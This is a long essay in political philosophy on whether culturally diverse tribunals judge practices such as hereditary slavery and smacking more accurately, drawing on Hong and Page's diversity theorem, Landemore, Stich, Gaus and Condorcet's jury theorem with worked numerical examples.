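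Hadijatou Mani's case is an example of how this might work. Because she could take her complaint to a regional court, judges from other countries had to consider whether the 1926 definition of slavery covered her situation. They published their reasons, so later courts can rely on the ruling or explain why it was mistaken.

On Buchanan's argument, the diversity of the people who can bring challenges matters at least as much as the diversity of the bench. Nine judges from one country who had to answer complaints from all over the world could learn more than nine judges from nine countries whose rulings nobody could question. A tribunal should therefore improve over time, as cases and objections accumulate, but the argument gives no strong reason to expect a new tribunal's first ruling to be better just because its members come from different places.

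Agreement between institutions can also be misleading. Courts follow earlier decisions and governments respond to pressure from powerful allies, so ten courts may agree without each having tested the claim independently. Removing a question from debate also protects a bad ruling as much as a good one. Buchanan explains what would make human rights institutions worth trusting, but we would need evidence about how particular institutions work to know whether they meet that standard.

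### Hearing people without giving them a vote

If outsiders and former slaves have useful knowledge, a tribunal could call them as witnesses and leave the decision to its judges. Sen would not object, because he wants distant people to inform a society's judgment but "not as arbitrators". He also distinguishes a member's right to take part from the value of having something illuminating to say.

He illustrates this with an American dispute about the death penalty. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled against executing people for crimes they committed as juveniles. At his confirmation hearing for chief justice, John Roberts objected to relying on a German judge because no president accountable to the American people had appointed that judge. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority, asked why judges should not consult a foreign judge's opinion as readily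 as a professor's article. Roberts was worried about who had power over the law, while Ginsburg was interested in what judges could learn. A court can satisfy both by reading the German judge's opinion and still deciding the case itself.

However, the effect of testimony depends on who hears it. Hadijatou Mani was not a member of the regional court, yet its judges ruled for her. The judge in Niger who thought that a free man could marry a slave had also heard her case. The two courts applied different law, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judges. But the case shows that a victim can present her case and still face a judge who accepts the custom she is complaining about.

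The best argument for giving the people affected a seat on the tribunal is that witnesses answer questions chosen by other people and then leave. They cannot correct a judge who misunderstands them during private deliberations, or suggest a better criterion. Anderson wants the people affected to help interpret the evidence, and a witness usually has little chance to do that.

A tribunal member can influence a ruling more by taking part in the proceedings than by voting. On a panel of nine, one member's vote decides the case only when the other eight split evenly. If each of them votes independently and is equally likely to go either way, this happens about 27% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of voting to tolerate the practice, it happens less than 5% of the time. A lone member who faces a widespread prejudice will therefore have to persuade her colleagues. A tribunal could let her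 question witnesses, join the discussion and comment on the draft ruling without giving her a vote. Having a vote might still make her colleagues listen more carefully, but we can learn how much difference it makes only from studies of real juries and courts.

There is also good reason to exclude judges, but only those with a stake in the particular case. Hadijatou Mani could not fairly have judged her own master, but a tribunal could still seat someone of slave descent who had no connection with either side.

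### Elites and outsiders

The members of a diverse tribunal may speak for the people at the top of each society. International judges need an advanced education and usually some connections, which few victims of hereditary slavery have. A Malian judge might therefore come from a family that once owned slaves. She would make the tribunal more diverse in nationality, and perhaps in religion, but no more representative of the people harmed. Similarly, Plato and Aristotle would have been obvious choices if ancient Athens had sent members to an international panel on infanticide.

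The tribunal could instead ask an organisation such as Temedt, the Malian association that campaigns against slavery, to nominate a member. The nominee would probably be an activist with firm opinions. Standpoint theory partly supports this choice, because activists are often the people who have compared their experiences with others' and thought about the causes. But they may be unlike most of the people they represent. It would be sensible to choose two members by different routes, and to hear testimony from people of slave descent who belong to no organisation.

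Outsiders can bring prejudices too. A judge may find a foreign custom disgusting because it is unfamiliar, and mistake the disgust for moral insight. Sen replies that listening to an argument is different from accepting it. That works well as long as the outsiders only give advice, but doesn't help much when they have enough votes to decide the case. All six judges in the majority in Tyrer's case came from outside the United Kingdom, and they overruled the islanders.

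Outsiders with votes need other checks. The tribunal can require them to give reasons based on what the practice does to people, and it can draw them from societies with different customs, so that they are less likely to share the same prejudice. It can also apply the same scrutiny to the outsiders' own countries, so that Western judges, for example, learn about their own customs too. Sen's examples of practices that would benefit from a distant view include both stoning in Afghanistan under the Taliban and capital punishment in China and the United States.

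### Choosing members for what they know

These arguments favour including particular people, but give little support to making a tribunal as varied as possible. A panel on hereditary slavery with nine lawyers from nine countries would have more national variety than a panel with five Malians. But if two of those Malians were of slave descent and had spent years working with others to escape the effects of slavery, the second panel would probably know much more about the practice.

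For smacking, the useful additions might instead include a social worker from a country that has banned it, a parent who has faced investigation, and an adult who grew up in a violent home and has since worked with others who did. Their ethnicity or religion would matter only if it had shaped how smacking or the ban affected them.

A permanent court cannot choose its whole bench in this way, but it can change part of the bench for each case. The European Court of Human Rights already includes a judge from the country whose conduct is in question, which is why Fitzmaurice sat in Tyrer's case. That rule ensures that a judge knows the country's law, but it does not bring in people subject to the punishment. A value tribunal could use the same method to add one member from the people a practice affects and another from a society that has given it up.

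## Whether the theorem applies when the judges hold different values

People who have lived under a practice, or in a country that has given it up, often differ in what they care about as well as in what they know. A tribunal that seats them will probably gain value diversity along with cognitive diversity. Defenders and critics of the diversity argument first disagree about whether it still holds when values differ. The theorem's proof, as it stands, does not hold in that case, because it assumes that all agents share one value function.

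### Where the proof needs shared values

In Hong and Page's model, agents search for *x**, the solution with the highest value according to the value function *V*. No agent swaps a solution for one with a lower *V*, so an agent that reaches *x** stays there, and a group never returns to a solution it has left (once ties are ruled out). *V* is also the measure by which one agent counts as the best and the random group counts as better still.

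One part of the proof doesn't depend on *V*. The bound (|*X*| − 1)(1 − *m*)ⁿ shows that a large random group is very unlikely to share a sticking point other than *x**. This requires only that, for each solution other than *x**, somebody in the pool would move on from it, which can be true of agents who disagree about values. But if they disagree, somebody may want to move on from *x** as well, and then there may be no solution at which the whole group is content to stop.

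The agents must also be able to tell when a proposal is better. Landemore describes this oracle assumption as the presence of a machine, person or intuition that lets the group judge accurately, and with little effort, how good any proposal is. She later added that members need only a rough idea of how good the proposals are. She pointed out that the assumption doesn't make a problem trivial, because somebody still has to think of the solution.

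Shared values and an oracle are different requirements. Two judges who care only about children's welfare share a value function, but they lack an oracle if they can't tell whether a smacking ban would improve that welfare. The two brothers who agree on every fact about smacking can each tell how good a ban would be by his own values, but they disagree because their values differ. *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises the oracle assumption for underestimating how complex political problems are, though it argues that diversity can still help with complex problems.

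Landemore relies on both requirements in an example about three members of the French parliament choosing a city for a pilot programme. She gives each city an objective value: Marseille 7, Paris 8, Grenoble 9 and Caen 10. One member proposes Marseille and another suggests Paris, which the first admits is better. The third thinks Paris is too expensive and suggests Grenoble, and they finally settle on Caen, which is less polluted. But a member who wanted the programme to reach as many people as possible could know all this about Caen and still prefer Paris. The discussion reaches Caen because Landemore has already settled how much size, cost and pollution matter.

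### One judge ranks two laws differently

The earlier four-solution example shows how much damage a single disagreement can do. Suppose that the agents are judges and the solutions are laws on corporal punishment. Agent 2 gives more weight to parental authority than the others, so she ranks C above D.

| Solution | What the law allows parents to do | Value to agents 1 and 3 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
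| A | Hit a child with or without an implement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | Hit a child, but not with an implement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Give a mild smack only | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | Use no physical punishment | 1 | 0.75 |

Agents 1 and 2 used to reach D from every starting point because agent 2 could always move from C to D, but she no longer wants to. If the search starts at A and goes to agent 1 first, agent 1 moves to C and both stop there. If agent 2 goes first, she moves to B and agent 1 moves on to D. Agent 2 will then move back to C if she can find it from D.

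The effect on agents 2 and 3 is worse. This weaker pair used to beat agent 1 by always reaching D, but now they stop at C unless they start at D. By the values that agents 1 and 3 hold, the pair now averages at most 0.8125. A large random mix of all three agents, taking turns in random order, averages about 0.86 even if agent 2 can't move back from D. Agent 1 averages 0.875 alone, so ability now trumps diversity, although no agent has become less skilful.

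The damage depends on which agent holds the unusual ranking. If agent 3 held it, the group could still get from C to D, because agent 2 would take that step. But if agent 3 could also find C from D, she would move the search back to C, agent 2 would move it to D again, and this could go on forever.

A search that stops at C has succeeded perfectly by agent 2's own values. We could call it a failure only if we showed that she is wrong about parental authority, and neither the theorem nor the simulation bears on that.

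### Stich's objection

The political theorist Stephen Stich raised this problem in a 2014 critique of Landemore. He argued that her model must include value diversity to apply to the real world, but that including it undermines her argument that democracies decide better than groups of experts.

He first argues that disagreement about values can end deliberation too soon. He imagines two non-experts, Bev and Doug. If Bev proposes something that Doug doesn't consider an improvement, they may get stuck close to where they began, unless the proposal leads Doug to think of another option they both prefer. Experts can get stuck too, but usually at a better solution, because each of them can get further alone. The sooner a discussion stops, the more its result depends on individual ability.

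In a typical run of Hong and Page's simulation, the random agents were 1.5 points behind the best agents when working alone and 1.5 points ahead after searching as a group. If a quarrel stopped both groups early enough, the random group would finish behind.

Stich also thinks Landemore has no adequate answer to the question of whose values set the standard of correctness. If one policy is best by some people's values and another is best by other people's, a group can't be right or wrong until we know whose values count. He considers several standards she might use, including one from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which he sets aside because it concerns only facts. He also argues that a case for democracy should be able to convince the people it is addressed to. Somebody who cares most about parental authority has little reason to prefer a procedure because its results are good by the values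 of people who don't.

The two points are harder to combine than they look, because Stich needs a standard to claim that experts get stuck at a better solution, and he has just argued that Landemore lacks one. He can answer that the experts' solution may be better by both Bev's values and Doug's. That is plausible when the experts know more about what works, but less plausible when the dispute is only about values.

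His argument also favours experts only if they are at least as likely as other people to agree. Stich thinks people with similar values will plausibly agree more often, which is reasonable, but nine lawyers might be as divided about smacking as nine people chosen by lot. If a tribunal's members were chosen because they agree, they could easily share a mistake about values and never discuss it.

### Landemore's reply and the Wason task

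In her reply, also published in 2014, Landemore defended leaving fundamental value diversity out of her model, and said she was working on a more complex version that would include it, along with strategic behaviour. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, accept that diversity of fundamental values would make it harder for a group to solve a problem, though they think the model can accommodate some less fundamental differences. Landemore and Stich therefore largely agree about how deep disagreement would affect the model, but disagree about whether a useful model of politics can leave it out.

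A model meant to isolate the effect of adding people can reasonably leave out differences in values. Landemore chose her example of muggings in New Haven partly because the standard of correctness is less controversial there than in, say, health care reform. A value tribunal can't choose its problems this way. People bring a practice before it because they disagree about whether anyone should tolerate that practice.

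Landemore supports the oracle assumption with a puzzle from psychology, the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

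According to Landemore, people typically get the task wrong 90% of the time but recognise the right answer 95% of the time once somebody explains it. Groups therefore do much better than individuals. If each of nine people has a 10% chance of solving the task alone, and their chances are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will solve it. That person can then convince the others.

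This depends heavily on the second figure. Suppose one member of the nine-person panel has the right answer and needs four others to accept it for a majority. If each of the other eight has a 95% chance of accepting it, the right answer is almost certain to win. If each has a 20% chance, it wins about 6% of the time. Adding people who might find the right answer therefore helps little when the others are unlikely to accept it.

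In the Wason task, everybody accepts the rule and can check the proposed answer card by card. Judges who disagree about smacking have no equivalent procedure. One judge might explain clearly why a child's bodily integrity matters more than parental authority, and another might follow every step and still disagree without making a demonstrable mistake. If the whole panel came to agree, the reason might be a good argument or merely a persuasive speaker. Psychologists can tell which it was in the Wason task because they already know the correct answer.

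### Page on ends and means

In *The Difference*, Page treated differences in values as a separate problem. He distinguished fundamental preferences, which are about ends, from instrumental preferences, which are about means. Two judges who both want fewer injured children may disagree about whether a ban or free parenting classes would prevent more injuries. Page thought this instrumental disagreement could be useful because it comes from different beliefs about how the world works. Fundamental disagreement, like that between the two brothers, creates a problem.

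But he also thought that differences in fundamental preferences, though their direct effects are bad, often produce the useful kind of diversity. People acquire the skills that help them get what they want, so people who want different things tend to learn different skills. A campaigner for parents' rights, for example, may know a lot about how investigations of families go wrong because she cares so much about parental authority. A tribunal might have trouble finding that knowledge in someone who didn't share her values.

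This weakens Landemore's defence of leaving value diversity out of the model. If cognitive diversity and value diversity tend to occur together, a model that adds the first while holding values fixed includes the benefit of a varied group but omits a drawback that usually accompanies it.

Different values don't always do much harm. Page imagines that Gwen and Tess have different goals but also think differently. Gwen may find a solution that Tess can improve, and both may prefer the result. This is possible, but how much it matters for a tribunal depends on how often it would happen.

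### Gaus on learning from people we find unintelligible

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus adapted Hong and Page's model to the search for a just society. His most important change was to make values part of a perspective. A perspective on justice includes standards for evaluating a society, a view of which features matter, a prediction of how those features will work together, and a sense of which societies are similar (Gaus 2018). People with different perspectives may therefore disagree about how just a society is.

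He accepts that such people can help one another, and uses a small model to show the kind of problem they might help with. A society has to organise four things: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can leave each to the market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote, which gives 81 arrangements. At present a bureaucracy provides public goods and the market does the rest. A socialist who scores the justice of this arrangement at 50 wants votes to decide everything except private goods. If the society first puts public goods to a vote, it moves closer to her ideal, but the rich may control the vote and justice may fall to 40. If it lets a bureaucracy set incomes, justice may rise to 60, but she thinks of this as a step away from the ideal.

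Someone else might see rule by bureaucrats as a stage on the way to democratic control. On that view, the socialist no longer has to choose between an immediate gain in justice and progress towards the ideal, because the same step brings both. Gaus calls this sort of benefit the Fundamental Diversity Insight. A group with one perspective is apt to get stuck at a poor solution, and people with a different one can point out better options close by.

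The obstacle is what he calls the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. A radically different perspective may have the most to teach us, but is also the hardest to make sense of. If a radical atheist thinks religious people are demented, and they think evil has infected him, neither will take much interest in what the other discovers.

Page responded to the book in 2018. He conceded that a society choosing its institutions surely has no oracle, though something like one exists for writing computer code or designing a wing. But he pointed out that an unfamiliar proposal can be easy to judge. If a production team is planning to film in Boston, a colleague who thinks of cities in alphabetical order might suggest Boulder. Nobody else would have thought of it, but they could all assess it. Still, Page agreed that large social changes are more like rewriting long stretches of an animal's DNA, where we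 may have no idea what would happen.

A smacking ban is probably somewhere between the two. Many states already have one, so a tribunal could learn a good deal about its effects. But the judges could not learn from those states how much weight to give to parental authority.

Gaus's remedy for the dilemma is a network. An evangelical Christian and a radical atheist may refuse to listen to each other, but the evangelical may talk to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist, so ideas can pass in both directions. A tribunal could partly copy this by including members who are on good terms with both sides. But each person in the chain passes on only what they find sensible, so the ideas that reach the other side may be the ones it was most likely to accept without an intermediary.

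A bigger difficulty in applying the remedy to a tribunal is that a tribunal has to give one ruling that binds everyone. Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, defends moral diversity as a resource that helps free societies discover better ways of living. Such a society can benefit without agreeing on anything, since each group can adopt the discoveries it likes and ignore the rest. Gaus also deliberately avoids sorting perspectives into reasonable and unreasonable ones, and such sorting is very close to what a value tribunal exists to do.

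### A moral truth that the judges can recognise

Defenders of the diversity argument might reply that there is a correct ranking of practices, whatever anyone thinks. *V* could stand for that ranking, and judges whose values differed from it would be mistaken. Landemore (2009), in *Democratic Reason*, leaves aside what makes a choice right and asks readers to accept that a standard independent of the procedure exists. Estlund and Landemore note that theories like Landemore's generally assume that some political decisions are morally wrong. The two add that someone who denied all moral truth would also have to deny that any society ought to respect rights or avoid wars of conquest.

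That is a fair answer to the sceptic, but the theorem requires both that a truth exists and that every agent can tell which of two solutions is better. Agents need this ability for the search to find better solutions. If half the judges can't recognise the truth, the search will get stuck just as it would if there were no truth.

Almost any judge today can recognise that slavery is wrong, so the reply succeeds on that question, but a tribunal hardly needs help with it. A tribunal would have needed help when slavery was widely accepted, but slaveholders then failed to recognise the right answer even when they heard it. Both sides of the debate over corporal punishment have heard each other's arguments many times, so if there is a truth about mild smacking, many intelligent people evidently can't recognise it yet.

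Stich objects that appealing to an absolute standard will not convince people who reject the standard. If Landemore replied that everyone would accept the standard under ideal conditions, she would again be describing an idealised world. The objection matters for whether people would accept a tribunal's rulings, but less for whether the rulings were correct, since a correct ruling on birching would still be correct if nobody on the Isle of Man believed it.

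Some philosophers would give up the independent standard instead. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* argues that a democratic decision is legitimate if the process behind it meets certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, partly because this respects reasonable disagreement about values. That could be a good reason to have a diverse tribunal, but it can't be a reason to expect fewer false exclusions or false tolerations, since both presuppose an independent standard.

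If the judges could recognise moral truth, the theorem might apply to a tribunal's whole search, including the search for the right line between tolerable and intolerable practices. The other replies make more limited claims.

### Provisional votes

Landemore suggested to Stich, in conversation, that a divided group could vote to provisionally adopt one proposal, or one set of values, and continue the search from there.

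Stich thought this would create two problems. One is path dependence, because a group that picks the wrong proposal early may never find the best one. The other is complexity. To be sure of finding the best solution, the group would have to remember every provisional choice and be ready to go back to it. With ten disagreements between two options each, there could be 1,024 routes to explore.

Path dependence can arise even among three judges with clear views. Suppose they must choose whether to leave smacking legal, ban it without penalties, or ban it and prosecute. The first judge, who cares most about parents, prefers the options in that order. The second wants a ban without penalties and would rather prosecute than leave smacking legal. The third wants prosecutions, but thinks a law nobody enforces is worse than no law. By two votes to one, they prefer leaving smacking legal to a ban without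 penalties, a ban without penalties to prosecution, and prosecution to leaving smacking legal. If they vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third will win, whichever option it is.

The four-solution example has a further problem. At C, agents 1 and 3 would outvote agent 2 in favour of D, but only agent 2 can find D from C, and she has no reason to mention an option she opposes. The tribunal would have to persuade its members to describe such options, which an honest judge might be more willing to do than a campaigner.

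Provisional votes work better for choosing a criterion than for deciding a verdict. The judges in Tyrer's case could adopt a reading of "degrading", see how it worked, and leave later courts to revise it. Their choice still shaped what followed, because it made the evidence on deterrence irrelevant. In a slavery case, a panel that agreed about slavery could vote on a working definition and test it on the treatment of someone like Hadijatou Mani. A provisional vote to ban smacking would let a country see the ban's effects, but reversing it later would not undo the prosecution of parents in the meantime.

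### Options that are better by everyone's values

A group doesn't need to agree on a complete ranking if everyone prefers the same option. Stich grants that one proposal may be the best, or at least as good as any other, by every set of values in the group, so that it would be correct whichever set was right. He cites Sen's view that such cases may be the most pressing cases of injustice, but adds that not all political problems are like this.

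A search could follow this rule by moving only when at least one judge thinks the new option is better and none thinks it is worse. In the example of the four laws, the judges all agree that B is better than A and C is better than B, so they could move from A to C, which would protect children from beatings with belts and canes. They would stop only when they had to choose between C and D.

The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the judges' values become more diverse. If two judges ranked a pair of options independently and at random, they would agree half the time, and nine such judges would all agree only once in 256 times. Real judges' values have much more in common than that, but greater diversity of values would still make agreement less likely. Value diversity therefore adds places where the group gets stuck because somebody objects, which is the opposite of the effect of cognitive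 diversity, where somebody can see a way forward.

Even hereditary slavery doesn't strictly meet the test, because freeing a slave is not an improvement by the values of a master who prizes his rank above everything. To get the right answer, the tribunal has to leave his values out of the comparison. It may have excellent reasons to do so, but it has then already decided whether those values should count, which was the question before it. Sen's version avoids this to some extent by considering only values that survive public scrutiny, but the result then depends mostly on that scrutiny.

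On smacking, the rule would support measures that few people on either side would oppose, such as help for parents who want to stop. It would not settle whether to ban a mild smack, and if the judges did nothing whenever they disagreed, the practice would stay legal. The rule would therefore rarely produce a false exclusion but could produce many false tolerations. It is most useful for choosing remedies and identifying the worst forms of a practice, on which people with quite different values often agree.

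### Questions of fact

The most promising reply applies the theorem only to the factual parts of a case. Judges who disagree about parental authority can still work together to find out what smacking does to children. They have a common aim, and evidence can eventually show who was right.

According to Stich, Landemore herself expected her argument to settle questions of fact, which people can check with their senses. Stich thinks the theorem can still apply when people make factual mistakes, if the mistakes are not very large, and that much depends on whether people correct them as they talk. He also describes disputes that factual evidence can't settle even among people with the same values. Two people might agree about every physical fact of a fetus's development and still disagree about whether it is the kind of thing that has rights. People who agree about the effects of smacking may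 likewise disagree about whether a small child has rights against its parents.

In a slavery case, the factual questions include whether a woman can leave the household, who keeps what she earns, and what happens to people who try to escape. Niger's lawyers disputed facts of this kind when they described Hadijatou Mani as a fairly contented wife. A former slave, an anthropologist and a police officer might each think of questions that the others would miss. They might also raise different questions about which measures free people in practice, since Mali's law of 2024 still has to be enforced.

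In a case about smacking, the panel could search for better ways to separate the effects of smacking from those of poverty, or for ways to reduce smacking without taking parents to court. Hong and Page's model is at least relevant to these searches. Judging how harmful a smack is would be an estimate, which needs a different method. In *Deliberation and disagreement*, Landemore and Page argue that a group solving a problem should ideally end in consensus, but that a group making a prediction may do better if its members keep their different views and combine them. A tribunal that pressed its members to agree on the size of the harm could lose some of the benefit of their differences.

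Restricting the theorem in this way leaves out the last step, which is deciding what to do. A panel might agree that a ban on smacking would spare a thousand children from it for every parent put on trial, and still disagree about whether to introduce the ban.

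## When voting by diverse judges reduces error

A panel that agrees about what a smacking ban would do, but not about whether to introduce it, will eventually have to vote. Voting, like averaging, is a form of aggregation, which combines the members' judgments by a fixed rule whether or not they can persuade one another. Aggregation still needs a standard of correctness, since otherwise nobody could say that the combined judgment contained less error. But it doesn't need the oracle assumption, because members don't have to recognise the right answer when somebody else proposes it. At a cattle fair in 1906, for example, the scientist Francis Galton came across a competition to guess the slaughtering weight of an ox. The middle guess was within 0.8% of the true weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021).

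### Why the theorem cannot cover verdicts

Weymark (2014), in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy*, showed that Hong and Page's theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no vote, because a choice between two options cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

Suppose the only options are "tolerable" and "abhorrent", and "abhorrent" is right. Judges never move to a worse answer, so a judge who starts at the right answer stays there. Under the diversity assumption, some judge can leave the wrong answer, and she can only move to the right one. She therefore ends up at the right answer from both starting points, which contradicts the difficulty assumption that every judge fails from at least one.

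In the four-solution example, the weaker agents won because one could stop at an intermediate solution and another could continue from there. A yes-or-no question has no intermediate solutions, so a judge who recognizes the wrong answer already knows the right one and leaves nothing for another judge to improve.

Weymark observes that deliberative assemblies often consider only two options. Courts do so all the time. The judges in Tyrer's case could search among many readings of "degrading", but then had to decide whether the birching was degrading or not. Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, treats the final vote as prediction, so Weymark's result does not affect that part of her argument, but it does mean she can't use the theorem for a deliberation that begins with only two options. Duijf, in *Diversity and ability*, argues that earlier work had left a gap here,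 and models such deliberation as an exchange of evidence that may be misleading.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose that three judges estimate how many children in a thousand suffer some lasting harm because their parents smack them, and that the true figure is 60. Let *s*ᵢ be the estimate of judge *i*, θ the true value, *n* the number of judges and *c* the average of their estimates. Then

(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

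The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the average of the judges' squared errors, and the last is the variance of their estimates, which measures how spread out they are. Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem and sums it up as "crowd error = average error − diversity".

We can prove this by writing each judge's error as the difference between her estimate and the average estimate, plus the difference between the average estimate and the truth. When we square these sums and average them, the cross terms cancel, because the judges' differences from the average add up to zero. Romaniega notes that this is a version of Pythagoras's theorem.

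The table applies the formula to four panels.

| Estimates | Average | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 60, 90 | 65 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
| 25, 40, 70 | 45 | 575 | 350 | 225 |
| 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 45, 60, 120 | 75 | 1,275 | 1,050 | 225 |

The first two panels are equally diverse, but the second has nine times the collective error because all its estimates are 20 lower. Each of the other two panels differs from the first in one estimate. Lowering the lowest estimate from 45 to 30 increases diversity and reduces the collective error to zero. Raising the highest estimate from 90 to 120 triples diversity, but the collective error rises from 25 to 225.

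The formula holds for all four panels, so it cannot show that adding diversity helps. A new or altered estimate changes both the diversity and the average individual error, and the formula doesn't determine which changes more. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) proves that the same formula holds for a family of error measures, but warns that the more diverse of two sets of estimates is sure to have the more accurate average only if the two sets have the same average individual error.

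Landemore overlooked this when she wrote that a unit of extra diversity reduces collective error as much as a unit of extra ability. Romaniega objects that nobody can change one while holding the other fixed. He also quotes a lecture in which Page said that a crowd can go badly wrong only if its diversity is small. The last panel in the table is a counterexample, with a large error and the most diversity of the four. (Romaniega acknowledges that Page is clearer about this in one of his books.)

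Ability matters more than diversity in one respect. Improving the judges' accuracy lowers the maximum possible error of the panel's average, but spreading out their estimates does not. A squared error can't be negative, so a panel's diversity can't exceed its average individual error. Judges whose estimates are very far apart must therefore include some who are badly wrong.

The formula guarantees that the average is at least as accurate as a judge picked at random, but not that it beats the best judge. In the first panel one judge is exactly right, so a tribunal that knew which one would do better to ignore the other two.

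### Errors that judges share

A better argument for diversity looks at how judges' errors go together before anyone knows what their estimates will be. Suppose that each judge's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. A correlation of 1 means that they always make the same mistake, and a correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistake gives no hint of another's. To find the variance of the average error, we add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by *n*². The result is

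σ²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ).

If nine judges each make errors with a variance of 100, each is typically wrong by about ten children in a thousand. Averaging their estimates reduces the error variance to about 56 if the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, and to 20 if it is 0.1.

Extra judges can't make up for a high correlation. As the panel grows, the 1/*n* terms shrink towards zero and the variance approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below 50. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 40 with only three judges.

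Low correlation can also make up for lower ability. By the formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.1 could each have an error variance of 278 instead of 100, and their average would still be as good as that of the nine judges with a correlation of 0.5. Each would typically be wrong by almost 17 children in a thousand instead of ten. This argument for diversity doesn't require any search, copies of agents or oracle, and it is the best formal case for a culturally diverse tribunal.

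The case depends on whether cultural diversity lowers the correlation between judges' errors. Fundação Bial's *Understanding the world collectively* lists three reasons why people's errors are correlated: they receive similar information, they share a historical and cultural background, and they have the same cognitive architecture. Choosing judges from different cultures weakens the second and perhaps the first, but does nothing about the third. Nine judges from nine countries will still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same flawed study of smacking. The correlations of 0.5 and 0.1 are only illustrations. A tribunal could measure its own correlation by asking its judges to estimate facts that researchers can check later.

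The formula also assumes that the judges' errors average out to zero. A slide by Page gives a more general version, which adds the square of the judges' average bias. If judges everywhere underestimate the harm by an average of ten children in a thousand, this adds 100 to the expected squared error of either panel, bringing it to about 156 for the similar judges and 120 for the diverse ones. Diversity then reduces the error by less than a quarter, rather than by almost two-thirds.

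A mixed panel can cancel some cultural biases if they point in opposite directions, but no mixture of cultures can remove a bias they all share.

### Slavery as an error of many cultures

Slavery is the clearest historical example of such a bias. The Code of Hammurabi, a Babylonian law collection from the 18th century BC, prescribed death for anyone who hid a runaway slave. In his *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, although he reported that others thought slavery unjust. The *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, a textbook of Roman law from AD 533, describe slavery as contrary to nature but part of the law of nations, which Roman lawyers defined as the rules that all peoples observe.

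The Roman view of slavery shows how far agreement between cultures can mislead. The Roman lawyers noticed a moral objection to slavery, but weighed it against the fact that everybody practised slavery. A tribunal with one judge from each people known to Rome would probably have confirmed their view, and most of the world did not reject that view until the 19th century.

These laws and books come from free people, so they are poor evidence of what slaves thought. In the terms of the formula, nine free judges from nine slaveholding peoples would have had a large bias in common. Replacing four of them with slaves from a single people might have reduced that bias more than drawing the judges from a wider range of nations. But it might not have, because someone can hate being a slave without opposing slavery itself.

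People today can't identify their own shared errors in the same way, but smacking children may be one. It is so common that, if it is abhorrent, a great many cultures are making the same mistake. In that case, as with infanticide in Athens, judges who had lived without the practice would reduce the bias more than judges of many nationalities who had all grown up with it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

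The classic result about verdicts is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns votes between two options, one of which is right. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is more than one half, and that the votes are independent. Under these conditions, a larger odd-sized group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

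1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works through a case where each juror is right 60% of the time. Three such jurors are all right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648, or 64.8%. This rises to 73% with nine jurors and about 98% with 101.

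If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority worse, and the best size for a jury is one, according to MathWorld. Nine judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time. If a free judge in some ancient city had a 10% chance of finding slavery abhorrent, a majority of nine such judges would have found it abhorrent less than once in a thousand trials. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), Condorcet advocated equal rights for women and for people of all races. If most of his contemporaries were wrong about these questions, his theorem implies that consulting more of them would have made a wrong majority more likely.

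Even if judges differ in ability, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as more vote, provided their votes are independent and their average competence stays above one half, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier proofs. But adding weaker judges can make a small tribunal less accurate. Suppose all judges err independently. Three who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two who are right 60% of the time reduces this to 87%, while adding two who are right 70% of the time raises it to 91%. Whether adding weaker judges for the sake of diversity reduces error therefore depends partly on how much weaker they are.

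### Diversity as independence

Diversity matters in the jury theorem because the theorem assumes that judges vote independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot is not enough to ensure this, because judges who never influence one another can still have the same misleading evidence or habits of thought.

For example, suppose a culture's habits and information help its judges in two cases out of three, and each judge is right in 80% of those cases. In the other third, the same habits and information mislead the judges, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. The majority of nine such judges is right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for nine independent judges who are equally accurate. Adding more judges from the same culture could never raise the figure above two-thirds. "The group cannot beat the facts,"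 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and the majority of a large panel would nearly always be wrong in the misleading cases.

Now suppose that the nine judges come in threes from three cultures, and that each culture misleads its judges independently of the others. A simple majority is then right 69% of the time. That is three percentage points better than the bench from one culture, while full independence would be seven points better. Nine fully independent judges who were each right only about 57% of the time, instead of 60%, would match the bench from one culture. So diversity can make up for some lack of ability in voting, but not much with these figures.

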